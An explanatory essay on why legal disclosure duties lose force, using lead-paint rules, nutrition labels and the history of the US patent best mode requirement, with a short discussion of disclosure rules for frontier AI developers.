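# Why legal duties to disclose lose their force, and what would keep AI developers' duties enforceable

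## What a disclosure duty is and what makes it enforceable

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to give specified information to a regulator, a counterparty or the public. Lawmakers usually impose such duties because one party knows something another needs and would rather not reveal it. Companies that sell shares owe disclosure duties to investors, food makers owe them to shoppers, and people who sell old houses owe them to buyers. More recently, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have written disclosure duties for developers of the most capable AI models.

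A disclosure duty can stop working without anyone repealing it. American patent law still requires inventors to disclose the best way they know of carrying out an invention, but since 2011 withholding it has not put the patent at risk. This can happen because the requirement to disclose is only one part of a disclosure duty, and the other parts can fail separately.

### The parts of a disclosure duty

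People who buy older homes in the United States receive a lead-paint disclosure form. Lead from old paint can permanently damage young children's brains, and in 1992 Congress required sellers and landlords to tell buyers and tenants what they know about lead paint in the home. The rule appears in the U.S. Code as *Disclosure of information concerning lead upon transfer of residential property*.

| Part | What it settles | The lead-paint rule |
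|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Who must disclose | The seller or landlord; an agent must make sure they comply |
| Trigger | The fact or event that makes the duty apply | Offering a home built before 1978 for sale or rent |
| Content | What the speaker must disclose | Lead paint or lead hazards the speaker knows of, any inspection report the speaker has, and a government pamphlet |
| Recipient | Who gets the information | The buyer or tenant, before a contract binds them |
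| Verification | How someone else can find out whether the disclosure is true and complete | Ten days in which a buyer may have the home inspected |
| Enforcer | Who has the legal power to act on a breach | Federal housing and environmental officials, and the buyer or tenant, who can sue |
| Sanction | What the law does to someone who breaks the duty | Fines, and triple damages for a knowing breach; the sale stays valid |

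Home sellers must disclose only the lead they know about, and a fact sheet from the federal Environmental Protection Agency tells them they need not test for it. A seller who has never had the paint tested can comply fully by handing over the pamphlet and truthfully writing that he knows of no lead. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, complains that sellers and landlords have little or no incentive to look for problems that might complicate a deal. Any duty to report what one knows has this weakness, unless another rule requires people to find out.

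### Why silence is harder to catch than a lie

Suppose the seller has read and kept a five-year-old inspection report that found lead paint on the window frames. If he writes on the form that he has no reports, he has signed a statement that the buyer can later check against the facts. If he leaves the line blank, the buyer has no statement to check and must first suspect that a report exists, then look for it.

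The ten-day inspection can show the buyer that the paint contains lead, but it cannot show that the seller knew. His silence was unlawful because he knew, and the document that proves it is in his own drawer. Unless the earlier inspector kept a copy or a former tenant remembers the visit, the seller holds the only evidence that he broke the duty. This is normal for disclosure duties, because legislatures write them for information that outsiders cannot easily get for themselves.

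The same difficulty arises with laws that require AI developers to describe their training data, which *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines. If a developer lists a dataset, a checker with access to it can use statistical tests to check whether the model was trained on it, for instance by comparing the probability the model assigns to that text with the probability it assigns to text it wasn't trained on. Testing whether the developer listed *everything* is much harder, because the checker must already know which omitted data to test for.

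Silence can also be legally safer than a half-truth. *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) involved a company that stored heavy fuel oil and whose offering documents did not discuss a coming international limit on sulphur in ship fuel. Its shares fell 41 percent in 2018 when it announced that customers were renting less storage, and an investor sued. Securities regulations require companies to report known trends that are likely to affect their business, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that investors cannot sue over a breach of that duty under the antifraud rule invoked in the case, unless the silence made something the company did say misleading. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports the Court's illustration: a child who has eaten a whole cake and says nothing has made a pure omission, while one who tells his parents he had dessert has told a half-truth.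 The federal securities regulator can act against both, but investors can sue under that rule only over the half-truth.

### When disclosure pays

Economists have a simple way of putting these parts together. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from the alternatives. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, supplied the arithmetic: a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction counts, to a first approximation, as a punishment of $100. For disclosure duties it helps to split the chance of punishment in two, because finding a breach and acting on it are different jobs, which different people often do. Disclosure then pays when

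*d* × *e* × *S* > *G*

The chance of detection, *d*, is the chance that an enforcer learns the speaker withheld something. The chance of enforcement, *e*, is the chance that an enforcer who has learned of the breach brings a case and wins it. *S* is the speaker's loss from the sanction if that happens. *G* is the gain from silence, meaning the losses the speaker avoids by not disclosing, such as a lower price, a lost customer or a lawsuit.

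In an example with invented numbers, disclosing the old report would lower the price of the house by $15,000. A buyer who finds out later has suffered $20,000 in damages, which the law triples to $60,000. If half of such buyers discover that the seller knew, and half of those sue and win, the seller's expected loss from silence is 0.5 × 0.5 × $60,000, or $15,000, and he has no financial reason to prefer either course. If the chance of detection falls to one in twenty, the expected loss drops to $1,500, and Congress would have to multiply the sanction by ten to restore it. Because the chance of detection, the chance of a successful suit and the size of the sanction are multiplied together, the expected loss is zero if any one of them is zero, however large the other two are.

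Each factor can fail on its own. The report in the drawer is a failure of detection. The best mode rule has had no effective sanction since 2011, so a patent would survive even if a court had perfect proof that the inventor held something back. American nutrition labels are mostly a failure of enforcement. Any competent laboratory can check what is in a box of cereal. Shen and colleagues, drawing on work by the law professor Lisa Heinzerling, recount that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested a random sample of products in 1994 and found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content. Even so, the FDA and the Department of Agriculture gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Federal law also gives shoppers no right to sue over them.

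Stigler wrote that an agency needs incentives, as well as a mandate, to enforce a law. One of his examples was a disclosure duty, the requirement to label furs and textiles truthfully. In fiscal 1966 the Federal Trade Commission inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases, and Stigler complained that the agency had no criterion for how much enforcement was enough.

The gain from silence matters as much as the three factors that weigh against it. A separate California law, passed in 2024, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Shen and colleagues expect the state to enforce it through a general consumer statute, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. But a developer that admits to training on copyrighted books gives the copyright owners material for a lawsuit. Shen and colleagues conclude that some developers may rationally decide not to comply.

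Larger fines are an obvious way to strengthen a disclosure duty and are easy to legislate, but Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly think a change in the probability of punishment affects offending more than a change in its size. He could find no prominent theory that explained why. Stigler added that punishing a minor offense too heavily can remove the extra deterrent to a worse one. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take five thousand. By the same reasoning, if the law punishes a late report as heavily as a concealed one, someone who has missed the deadline has no reason to come forward.

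### Habit, ethics and reputation

The main objection to this account is that people don't usually decide whether to disclose by multiplying probabilities. Many sellers would mention the lead because a family with a baby is moving in. Engineers and doctors disclose because their profession taught them to, and most firms fill in most forms out of habit.

American tax returns give the objection some support. The IRS, the federal tax agency, projects that Americans paid about 85 percent of the tax they owed for 2022 voluntarily and on time. But the detailed figures count against the objection, because people report income much more accurately when someone else reports it too. Johnson reports in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that taxpayers declare wages, which their employers also report to the agency, with 99 percent accuracy. For income that others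 report rarely or not at all, such as that of some sole proprietors, farmers and landlords, the net misreporting rate is about 55 percent.

Employers' reports to the IRS are not the only reason for high compliance on wages, because employers also withhold tax. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) explains that the 2022 projections largely assume that people comply as they did in audits from 2014 to 2016, and that statisticians add an estimate for income the auditors missed. These caveats are unlikely to account for the whole gap between 1 and 55 percent. Still, people do seem to report nearly half of the income that is hard to check. A vague fear of audit may explain some of that, but conscience is probably part of the reason too.

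Reputation is a different matter, because other people can only hold against someone what they have found out. One can write the objection into the condition:

*d* × *e* × *S* + *d* × *R* + *H* > *G*

*R* is the loss of reputation that follows when the concealment comes out, and *H* is the discomfort a person feels at hiding something, whether from conscience or from breaking a habit. *R* does not depend on an enforcer, which helps where agencies are weak, but it does depend on detection, so only *H* remains when nobody can check.

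The tobacco industry shows how long *R* can take to arrive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes cigarette makers whose own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, and who in 1954 were paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The companies profited from their silence for decades before litigation exposed their documents and ruined their reputations. A 1998 settlement committed them to payments estimated at $200 billion or more over the following 25 years.

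Concern for reputation can also discourage disclosure, since a company that discloses a failure may suffer for it at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI systems, argues that neither pressure from insurers nor voluntary reporting schemes will get developers to share embarrassing near-misses (accidents that almost happened), so governments will have to mandate some disclosure. It also cites evidence that insurers have at times helped their customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits.

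### What governments ask of AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the largest and most capable models, now face several such mandates. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the rules in California, New York and the European Union, which between them call for written safety frameworks, reports on models and their risks, and notice of serious incidents. Some of these rules cover a developer's internal use of its own models, including unreleased ones. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed that developers also report evidence of dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help cause mass harm, such as substantial help with biological weapons. Governments depend on the developers for nearly all of this information. According to the *International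 AI Safety Report 2026*, developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did in internal tests, but much of this stays unpublished. Once a model is on sale, officials can learn something from its users, independent researchers and the press. They lack these sources when only the company's own staff use a model, so they must generally ask the company for information or access. Kwon and Casper describe this problem as circular, because regulators need information to oversee internal use but can compel developers to provide it only if that oversight already exists. They contrast this with nuclear power, where American regulators keep inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data.

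## How the best mode requirement was enforced before 2011

A patent is a bargain between an inventor and the public. The inventor gets the right to stop others from using the invention for a limited time, now twenty years from the application date. In return, the inventor publishes a written description, called the specification, so that others can learn from it at once and copy the invention freely when the patent runs out.

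American law sets two separate standards for that description. The enablement requirement is that the specification must teach a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention. The best mode requirement is that the inventor must also disclose the best way she knows of doing so. *Is Best Mode the Worst?* (Markham, 2011) gives the example of a chemist who patents a method of making a drug. The method works without water, but she knows that adding water produces more of the drug and a better product. If her patent doesn't mention the water, other chemists can still make the drug from her description, so she has met the enablement requirement but violated the best mode requirement. Her gain from silence could be large, since competitors would use the inferior method until they discovered the benefit of water on their own.

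*Patent Reform and Best Mode* (Vacca, 2012) traces the best mode requirement to the first American patent statute, the Patent Act of 1790, which let an accused infringer defend himself by showing that the patentee had not told the whole truth about the invention. Congress thus relied on accused infringers to enforce disclosure from the start. In 1857 a federal court in Michigan explained that the inventor of a machine had to disclose the best method he knew of working it. Congress added the words "best mode" to the statute in 1870, but only for machines, and the Patent Act of 1952 extended the duty to every kind of invention. Under the 1952 wording the specification had to set out "the best mode contemplated by the inventor of carrying out his invention". Until 2011, a court could hold a patent invalid under the same Act if the inventor had not complied.

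### A test in two steps

Courts and patent examiners used a two-step test from *Chemcast Corporation v. Arco Industries Corporation* (1990), a decision of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases. They first asked whether the inventor, on the day he applied, knew of a way of carrying out the invention that he considered better than any other. This depended on the inventor's state of mind, and an inventor who had no preferred method owed nothing beyond enablement. If he did have one, they then asked whether he had described it well enough for a skilled person to carry it out. This second step was largely objective, and the answer depended on what people in the field already knew and on what the patent claimed.

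Chemcast made grommets, plugs that seal holes in the sheet metal of cars. Its founder, Phillip Rubright, designed one for Oldsmobile with a soft base and a harder locking part, and applied for a patent in 1976. When Chemcast sued a competitor, Arco, for infringement, Arco argued that Rubright had held back his best mode.

The trial court found that Rubright had known of only one version of his grommet. He made the locking part from a rigid PVC compound with a hardness of about 75 on the Shore D scale for hard plastics. He bought the compound, sold under the trade name R-4467, from Reynosol, which had spent 750 hours developing it for Chemcast. The court's finding settled the first step, because an inventor who has contemplated only one way of making something has a preferred way.

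Rubright failed the second step. In the specification, he recommended a rigid material "such as" polyurethane or polyvinyl chloride and wrote that any material measuring 70 or more on the Shore A scale would do. Shore A is a scale for soft rubber, and its top reading of 100 corresponds to only 58 on Shore D, according to the conversion chart quoted in the case. A skilled reader could not have inferred a hardness of 75 Shore D from this, and Rubright named neither the compound nor its supplier. The court held the disputed patent claim invalid.

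The Federal Circuit rejected Chemcast's excuses. At least eight other suppliers could have made a satisfactory compound, but that was relevant only to enablement, meaning whether others could make a grommet at all. Reynosol regarded the formula as a trade secret and sold the compound only to Chemcast. Rubright didn't know the formula, but the court held that he had to disclose what he did know, which was the trade name and the supplier. Otherwise inventors could escape the rule by signing exclusive contracts with their suppliers.

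An inventor could also break the rule by naming the preferred method without explaining how to carry it out. The Federal Circuit's *Spectra-Physics Inc v. Coherent Inc* (1987) concerned a gas laser in which copper cups carry heat from an electrical discharge, as hot as 6,000°C, to the wall of a ceramic tube. Copper and ceramic expand at different rates, so the joint between them must withstand repeated heating and cooling. Coherent's patents offered pulse soldering and two forms of brazing, which joins parts with a melted filler metal. The preferred filler was TiCuSil, an alloy of titanium, copper and silver.

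TiCuSil was hard to use. Researchers at Spectra-Physics, a competitor, had worked on similar lasers for two and a half years without getting a TiCuSil joint reliable enough to sell. Wayne Mefferd of Coherent had solved the problem with a six-stage heating schedule, no part of which appeared in either patent. He heated the parts to 750°C in a vacuum over at least an hour and a half, held them there for ten to fifteen minutes while lowering the pressure further, and then took about fifteen minutes to reach 850°C. After holding that temperature for a set time, he let the oven cool to 750°C, added argon gas and switched the oven off.

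The trial court ruled that the patents failed the enablement requirement because they omitted the schedule, but met the best mode requirement because the inventors had disclosed brazing. The Federal Circuit reversed both findings. It held that the patents were enabling because a skilled reader could build the laser with one of the other joining methods. But the inventors' best mode was TiCuSil brazing as Mefferd did it, and they had given no details of how he did it. Coherent argued that its settings would mean nothing to someone with a different oven. The court held that a complete lack of detail amounted to concealment, which could be accidental as well as deliberate, so the patents remained invalid.

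These rulings were demanding, but the duty had gaps that a careful applicant could use. Inventors did not have to say which of the versions they described was the best. Markham imagines a patent application that lists several hundred similar chemical compounds, one of them far more effective than the rest. The inventor has complied, even though readers may need months or years to find the right compound. Inventors also did not have to update the specification if they found a better method the week after applying.

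The duty also covered only what the inventor personally knew. In *Glaxo v. Novopharm* (1995), Glaxo, which employed the inventor and owned the drug patent, had deliberately withheld its preferred process for turning the compound into a medicine after its lawyers advised that the rule did not require disclosure. The Federal Circuit found no breach because it would not treat Glaxo's knowledge as the inventor's.

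### Who could catch a breach

Patent examiners could rarely enforce the rule because the application and the published literature were unlikely to reveal which method the inventor privately preferred. *The Best Mode Requirement* (2017), a chapter of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners, tells them to assume that the applicant has disclosed the best mode unless they have evidence to the contrary. It adds that a proper rejection on this ground is "extremely rare", because the necessary information usually comes out only in contested proceedings.

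Markham searched the published decisions of the patent office's appeal board from 1981 to 2009 and found only six in which an examiner had rejected claims for lack of a best mode. The board reversed the examiner in five and did not decide the issue in the sixth. As Vacca points out, applicants do not appeal every rejection, so examiners may have made others that stood. Vacca still thinks there was practically no risk that the patent office would detect a violation.

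Companies accused of infringing a patent had a reason to look for breaches of the best mode requirement and a legal means of doing so. If a company proved a breach, the patent claims it was accused of infringing became invalid and it owed nothing under them. It could look for evidence through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. In *Adams v. Dell* (2008), the computer maker Dell raised a best mode defence, and a court ordered the patent owner to hand over its secret source code because the code might show whether a best mode existed and whether the patents disclosed it. A California court had ordered a similar handover of trade secrets a year earlier, in *Memry v. Kentucky Oil Technology*.

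This arrangement needed no government inspectors. But it worked only when a patent was disputed, and since patent lawsuits cost millions of dollars, the disputed patents were presumably the valuable ones. An accused infringer also wants to invalidate the patent, not necessarily to make the missing information public. When Chemcast lost, Arco was free to sell the grommet, but the judgment did not require Reynosol to publish the formula of R-4467.

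Best mode challenges were rare and usually failed. Markham found that courts discussed a best mode challenge in only 50 of 7,891 reported district court patent cases from 2005 to 2009, or 0.6 percent, although not all of those cases were about validity. The challenge failed in 37 of the 50 and succeeded in nine. In the other four, it survived an attempt to have it thrown out before trial.

A defendant who won at trial could easily lose on appeal. In thirteen best mode cases from 2002 to 2009, the Federal Circuit upheld a finding of a breach once and overturned such findings five times. The court said in 2002 that it and its predecessors had invalidated patent claims on this ground only seven times, and Markham found one more case that it had missed. *Chemcast* and *Spectra-Physics* are among those eight.

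The rule looks stronger in older figures. A study of decisions from 1989 to 1996 by John Allison and Mark Lemley, which Markham cites, found that the best mode defence succeeded in 16 of 45 cases, or 35.6 percent. Markham takes this as further evidence that the defence seldom won. But it succeeded about as often as two other defences in the same study, lack of enablement (36.1 percent) and obviousness (36.3 percent), which is one of the standard grounds for attacking a patent.

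It is also hard to tell from the number of breaches whether a rule works. If most inventors complied, courts would find few violations, as Markham acknowledges. The sanction was severe enough to make this plausible, since the owner of a profitable drug might well disclose a manufacturing trick to avoid even a small chance of losing the patent. According to the USPTO, an applicant who had left out the best mode could not fix the omission by amending the application. This gave inventors a good reason to be thorough when filing, but not to admit an omission later.

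### The case for abolition

Large patent owners such as Eli Lilly, General Electric and 3M wanted Congress to abolish the best mode requirement. Its leading defenders were makers of generic drugs, who learn from the patents on brand-name medicines and often try to invalidate them. Both sides were arguing for their own interests, but most of the academics and official bodies that studied the rule also wanted to abolish it or change it substantially. A federal advisory commission recommended abolishing it in 1992. The National Research Council's *A Patent System for the 21st Century* (2004) made the same recommendation, which carried particular weight because the council advises the government on science and had no patents to defend.

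Its main complaint was that the exchange of documents and testimony before trial was long and expensive, because lawyers usually have to prove what an inventor was thinking from circumstantial evidence. It took the courts until 1990 to settle what Rubright had in mind when he applied for his patent in 1976. The patent scholar Donald Chisum, whose 1997 article Markham summarises, added that the boundaries of the rule were imprecise and that accused infringers with weak technical cases turned to it as a last resort. To critics, *Adams v. Dell* looked like a company using the defence to get at a rival's secrets. They were objecting to an opponent's ability to search the inventor's files, which was what made the rule enforceable.

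There was little evidence, however, that best mode added much to the cost of litigation. The 1992 commission offered none. In an informal survey reported by the National Research Council, 93 experienced patent litigators compared the costs of three features of litigation that the council thought wasteful. They ranked best mode "a distant third", behind disputes over whether someone had infringed deliberately and whether a patentee had deceived the patent office. Defenders of best mode also argued that opposing parties would demand much the same documents without it. Courts discussed best mode in fewer than one case in a hundred, so it seems unlikely to have driven the cost of patent litigation, although lawyers can run up large bills over an issue that no judge mentions.

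Foreign inventors had a more specific grievance. *The Pseudo-Elimination of Best Mode* explains that they could lose an American patent for following their own country's rules. An inventor might apply first at home, where the law did not ask for a best mode, and leave it out. If someone published something similar before she applied in the United States, she would need to rely on her earlier filing date. American law let her use that date only if the home application had included the best mode.

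Markham cites a 2005 count of 24 countries with a best mode requirement, including the United States, Australia, Canada and India. The National Research Council therefore overstated the case when it wrote that only the United States had one. The American Intellectual Property Law Association (AIPLA) supported removing the requirement partly to bring American law closer to that of other advanced countries. Inventors from countries without the requirement could still violate it unknowingly, but *The Pseudo-Elimination of Best Mode* questions the common assumption that many of them did.

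Critics also thought the public gained little from the requirement. The enablement requirement already made inventors provide a usable description, and Vacca notes that in fast-moving fields such as computing, the best mode at filing would probably be obsolete by the time the patent expired. The National Research Council also pointed to gaps in the duty. For example, inventors did not have to update their disclosures, and the duty did not cover what their employers knew. But a legislature can close such gaps, and Markham proposed requiring inventors to identify their best mode and keep it up to date until the patent was granted.

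Petherbridge and Rantanen, in *In Memoriam Best Mode*, argue that critics had overlooked a larger benefit. An inventor who withholds the best version of an invention can sometimes patent it later as an improvement. Markham's chemist could patent her basic process and, some years later, apply for a second patent on the process with water. The second patent might keep competitors from using the most profitable version long after the first had expired. If she had described the water in the first patent, she could not have patented that version later. The second patent would be public, but the proof that she knew about the water when she applied for the first would probably be in her own laboratory notebooks.

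## How Congress kept the best mode requirement and removed its penalty

President Obama signed the America Invents Act, the first major overhaul of American patent law in almost sixty years, on September 16, 2011. Most of the attention went to a rule giving priority to the first inventor to file an application instead of the first to invent. The change to best mode is in section 15, which is three short paragraphs long.

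Section 112(a) of the patent statute still requires every applicant to set out the best mode. Section 15 kept that requirement and amended section 282, which lists the defences available to someone accused of infringing a patent. One defence is that the patent fails a requirement of section 112. The U.S. Code now makes an exception for best mode, so failure to disclose it is no longer a basis on which a claim may be "canceled or held invalid or otherwise unenforceable". Each term rules out a different penalty. The Patent Office can cancel a claim when it reconsiders a patent it has granted. A court holds a claim invalid when the office should not have allowed it. A court holds a patent unenforceable when the owner behaved so badly in getting it that he may not use it against anyone, even if the invention deserved a patent.

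The change also protected existing patents, because Section 15 applied to every proceeding that began on or after the day of signing. An inventor who had hidden his best mode in 2003, when he could have lost the patent for it, no longer had to fear a new lawsuit over the omission.

Lawsuits already under way continued under the old rule. *The Inventor's Burden*, a note by the law firm Sunstein, describes one, *Anvik v. Nikon*, over machines that project circuit patterns for making flat-panel displays. One of Anvik's patents showed the illumination system as a box labelled with a letter, without further explanation. Nikon argued that the inventor had deliberately withheld details of the system, and a federal judge in Manhattan held all three disputed patents invalid. The firm expected an appeal. If Anvik had sued after the Act, Nikon could not have made this argument.

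### Are foreign applicants exempt?

Section 15 also changed the rules on priority, the right to rely on the date of an earlier application. An earlier U.S. application no longer has to disclose the best mode to support a priority claim, whether it is an ordinary application or a provisional one, which is a placeholder that holds a date for twelve months. For both kinds, the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents* now requires the earlier application to meet the standards of section 112(a) "other than the requirement to disclose the best mode".

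Congress added no such words to section 119(a), which governs earlier applications filed abroad. The omission is strange, because the hardship to foreign inventors was one of the main arguments for changing the law. *The Pseudo-Elimination of Best Mode* treats foreign applications as exempt, but Wegner (2016), in *The “New Kawai”*, argues that the wording still denies priority to a foreign application that doesn't disclose a best mode. On his reading, Congress gave relief only to applicants who file first in the United States.

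The statute favours the exemption, though only by inference. Section 119(a) has never mentioned best mode. It gives an application that relies on a foreign filing "the same effect" as if the applicant had filed it in the United States on the foreign date. Courts added the best mode condition to treat foreign and domestic filings alike. A domestic application now secures its filing date without disclosing the best mode, so equal treatment means that a foreign one should as well. Section 282 also supports the exemption, because it forbids using a missing best mode as a basis for holding a claim invalid. That would happen if an inventor lost her foreign date for lack of a best mode and a court then struck down her patent because of an article published between the foreign and US filing dates.

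Wegner's strongest evidence is that Congress wrote the exemption into two provisions but not into a third, section 119(a). Courts often treat an omission like that as deliberate. Here, though, it has an innocent explanation. The other two provisions referred to section 112 and so needed amending, while section 119(a) did not. Robert Armitage, a principal author of much of the Act, gave this explanation after it passed, as did a congressional staff member who had worked on it. Wegner objects that courts give little weight to what drafters say once a law is in force. He is right, but the argument rests on the text and doesn't depend on who made it. Still, the Federal Circuit had not decided the question when Wegner wrote, so a cautious foreign applicant would have had reason to include the best mode in her first filing at home.

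### Why not repeal?

Repeal would have been simpler to draft. Wegner's proposed bill would repeal the requirement by deleting a few phrases from the statute. Vacca traces the idea through six years of failed bills. A 2005 House bill would have abolished best mode but never left committee, and a 2006 Senate bill left the requirement unchanged. In 2007 Representative Mike Pence, who wanted full repeal, settled for an amendment that kept the duty but removed it from litigation. The House passed that bill, but the Senate never voted on it. A 2009 Senate bill revived the compromise, which became law in 2011.

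The House Judiciary Committee's report on the Act repeated the familiar complaints that best mode was subjective, unique to the United States and often out of date by the time of a lawsuit. These are reasons to abolish the duty and don't explain why Congress kept it. In favor of the duty, the committee wrote only that disclosure was an important part of the bargain behind patents. Armitage, whom Wegner quotes, said that simple repeal was not "within the realm of the politically possible" and that the reasons might defy rational explanation.

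The most likely reason is political. Generic drug makers and large patent owners were on opposite sides, and the compromise let Congress avoid voting against disclosure. If so, the patent owners gained much more from the compromise. Vacca finds it odd that defenders of best mode would have been satisfied, because Congress had milder options. For example, it could have ended invalidity as the ordinary penalty but kept the penalty for deceiving the Patent Office, or let challengers raise best mode before the office but not in court.

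Vacca also considers two more charitable readings. Congress may have meant section 15 as a first step, with full repeal to follow once everyone had got used to it, but fifteen years later the requirement is still in section 112(a). Or Congress may have been telling the Patent Office to start enforcing the best mode requirement itself, but the Office announced four days after the signing that its examination practice would not change.

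### What examiners and competitors can still do

The USPTO reasons that section 15 covers only disputes about the validity or infringement of patents, so examiners should apply the requirement to applications as they did before. In practice, they still assume that applicants have complied. An examiner who came across proof that an applicant had concealed the best mode could reject the application, but an inventor can't lose the patent for concealment at any later stage. Pence told the House that once the examiner is satisfied, "the issue is settled forever".

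To make examination more effective, Vacca suggests that examiners could use an existing regulation, Rule 1.105, to ask every applicant whether the inventor had a preferred method and where the specification describes it. The rule lets examiners demand information they reasonably need, and the Federal Circuit has read this power broadly. In *Star Fruits v. United States* (2005), the patent office had asked a plant patent applicant about sales of the plant anywhere in the world. The applicant refused because it thought the information was irrelevant to whether it deserved a patent. The office treated the application as abandoned, and the court upheld the office's power to ask.

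This would force an applicant who wanted to hide his best mode to lie about it. An applicant who merely leaves it out can say that he made no false statement. If he falsely told an examiner that he had no preferred method, he would be lying to a federal agency, a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Honest but careless applicants might also think harder if they had to answer a direct question. But prosecutors would still have to learn that the answer was false, and they would have only five years from the date of the lie to bring charges. Disputes over valuable patents often arise later than that. Vacca rejects the scheme, partly for this reason and partly because the threat of prosecution might deter honest inventors from applying, leaving the public with less information than before.

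Competitors can in principle file a protest, which urges the patent office to refuse a pending application. Wegner thinks this may be their only remaining option, and the office's manual for examiners lists a missing best mode among the grounds for a protest. But the deadline makes protests nearly useless. Unless the applicant consents, a protest must arrive before the office publishes the application or gives notice that it will allow it, whichever happens first. A competitor would therefore have to know about the application while it is still secret, and also know which method its inventor privately preferred. A former business partner might know both, but few other people would. The law also lets outsiders send documents to the examiner, but only patents, published applications and other printed publications, which don't usually reveal a method the inventor is trying to hide.

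Challengers cannot use post-grant review to enforce the best mode requirement. The America Invents Act created this procedure so that people could ask the Patent Office to cancel claims in a new patent without going to court. Section 321(b) limits them to the invalidity grounds in section 282, and Congress excluded best mode from those grounds. The Act's other new procedure, inter partes review, covers only challenges based on earlier patents and printed publications.

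### Disciplining patent attorneys

Section 15 protects patents but not the people who prepare them. Patent attorneys and agents owe the Patent Office a duty of candour, and the office can discipline those who break it. *The Pseudo-Elimination of Best Mode* notes that the office could in theory strike off practitioners who refuse to disclose best modes. Vacca sees the appeal, because few attorneys would risk their careers to protect a client's manufacturing secret.

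The threat works only against an attorney who knows what the client is hiding, and an attorney can avoid knowing by not asking or by arranging not to be told. The office must also act within ten years of the misconduct or one year of learning about it, whichever comes first.

Finding proof is the greater difficulty, and when section 15 removed the penalty for concealing a best mode, it also made concealment less likely to be detected. Accused infringers used to dig out the evidence, but they now gain nothing by proving that an inventor concealed his best mode. They have probably also lost much of their right to look. If they still demand the inventor's notebooks, Vacca expects that the patent owner could object and perhaps get a court order limiting the demand. A concealed best mode might still surface by accident, among papers handed over on some other issue, or in an antitrust suit alleging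 that the owner got the patent by fraud.

### Inequitable conduct and *Therasense*

Courts have long refused to enforce patents whose owners deceived the Patent Office to get them. Lawyers call this deception inequitable conduct, and before 2011 it could include hiding the best mode. Reinhardt (2012), in *In-Depth Look*, argues that the doctrine fits best mode poorly because it requires an overt misrepresentation, not just concealment. But Vacca cites a 2006 Federal Circuit decision, *Old Town Canoe v. Confluence*, which accepted that intentional concealment could be enough.

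The penalty for inequitable conduct was exceptionally harsh. A missing best mode invalidated only the claims it affected, but one proven deception made every claim in the patent unenforceable and could make related patents unenforceable too. Courts had also made the accusation easier to prove. They counted information as important even when it would not have changed the examiner's decision, and some let strong evidence of importance make up for weak evidence of intent. Defendants could add the accusation with little effort and defeat the whole patent if it succeeded. The Federal Circuit later cited an estimate that 80 percent of infringement cases included it.

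Applicants responded by sending examiners everything they could find, since no one could accuse them of hiding an earlier patent they had submitted. Examiners have limited time for each application, so a doctrine meant to keep the Patent Office informed made it harder for them to find the few relevant references among many marginal ones.

The full Federal Circuit tried to fix this in *Therasense v. Becton Dickinson* in May 2011. Abbott's patent covered test strips for measuring blood sugar. Abbott had persuaded the US patent office that readers of an earlier patent would have thought a sensor for whole blood needed a protective membrane. It did not disclose that it had told the European Patent Office the membrane in the same earlier design was optional. A trial court found inequitable conduct and held Abbott's patent unenforceable.

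The Federal Circuit sent the case back with a stricter test. An accused infringer now had to prove that the applicant specifically intended to deceive the office, and that intent had to be the single most reasonable inference from the evidence. The accused infringer also had to show that the office would have refused the claim if it had known the truth. The court made an exception to the second requirement for flagrant misconduct, such as filing a plainly false affidavit. Four judges dissented. They warned that applicants would have little reason to be candid, because an applicant caught hiding information that would have defeated a claim would often lose no more than if he had disclosed it.

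Deliberately concealing the best mode might have met even the stricter test, since an examiner who knew about the concealment should have rejected the application. But four months later Congress passed section 15, which includes the words "otherwise unenforceable". A defendant could argue that the problem is the deception, not the missing best mode. Vacca thinks this argument would fail because section 15 doesn't distinguish between direct and indirect reliance on best mode, and because Congress knew that litigants often presented best mode violations as inequitable conduct. A signed lie to an examiner would be a harder case, since the defendant could point to something worse than a failure to disclose, but he would still need evidence of what the inventor knew.

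Critics made much the same complaints about inequitable conduct as about best mode, but with better evidence. Lawyers pleaded inequitable conduct in 80 percent of cases, while Markham found courts discussing best mode in 0.6 percent. Pleadings and judicial discussion are different measures, but the gap is still large. The remedies were the wrong way round, because the weaker complaint led to the more drastic change. The Federal Circuit kept the penalty for inequitable conduct when deliberate deception was proven and had made a difference, while Congress removed the penalty for hiding a best mode even when the inventor did so deliberately. Congress could have kept the penalty for intentional concealment and spared inventors who had made an honest mistake.

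### The predicted effects

*The Pseudo-Elimination of Best Mode* predicted that those who kept obeying the requirement would be the most likely to suffer. American patent attorneys learned the requirement from their teachers and colleagues. Some draft from templates with a section for the "preferred embodiment", and all have promised to follow the patent office's rules to get a licence. Many would therefore keep disclosing best modes even though their clients no longer benefited. Foreign applicants had no such habit and had just seen Congress change the law for their benefit. If they stopped disclosing, or never started, they would learn from American patents while keeping their own best methods secret.

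This depends on attorneys continuing to disclose out of habit long after the penalty is gone. They might stop, because clients pay for their patents and can ask why the attorney is giving away a secret when the law no longer protects the public's right to see it. Honest applicants would then be at less of a disadvantage, but only because fewer of them would be disclosing.

The second prediction was more secrecy. Reinhardt expected sophisticated companies to protect one invention twice, by patenting the general idea and keeping the best way of using it as a trade secret. A competitor who independently worked out the better method might then infringe the patent by using it. When the patent expired, everyone else would still have to discover the details that made the invention worth selling.

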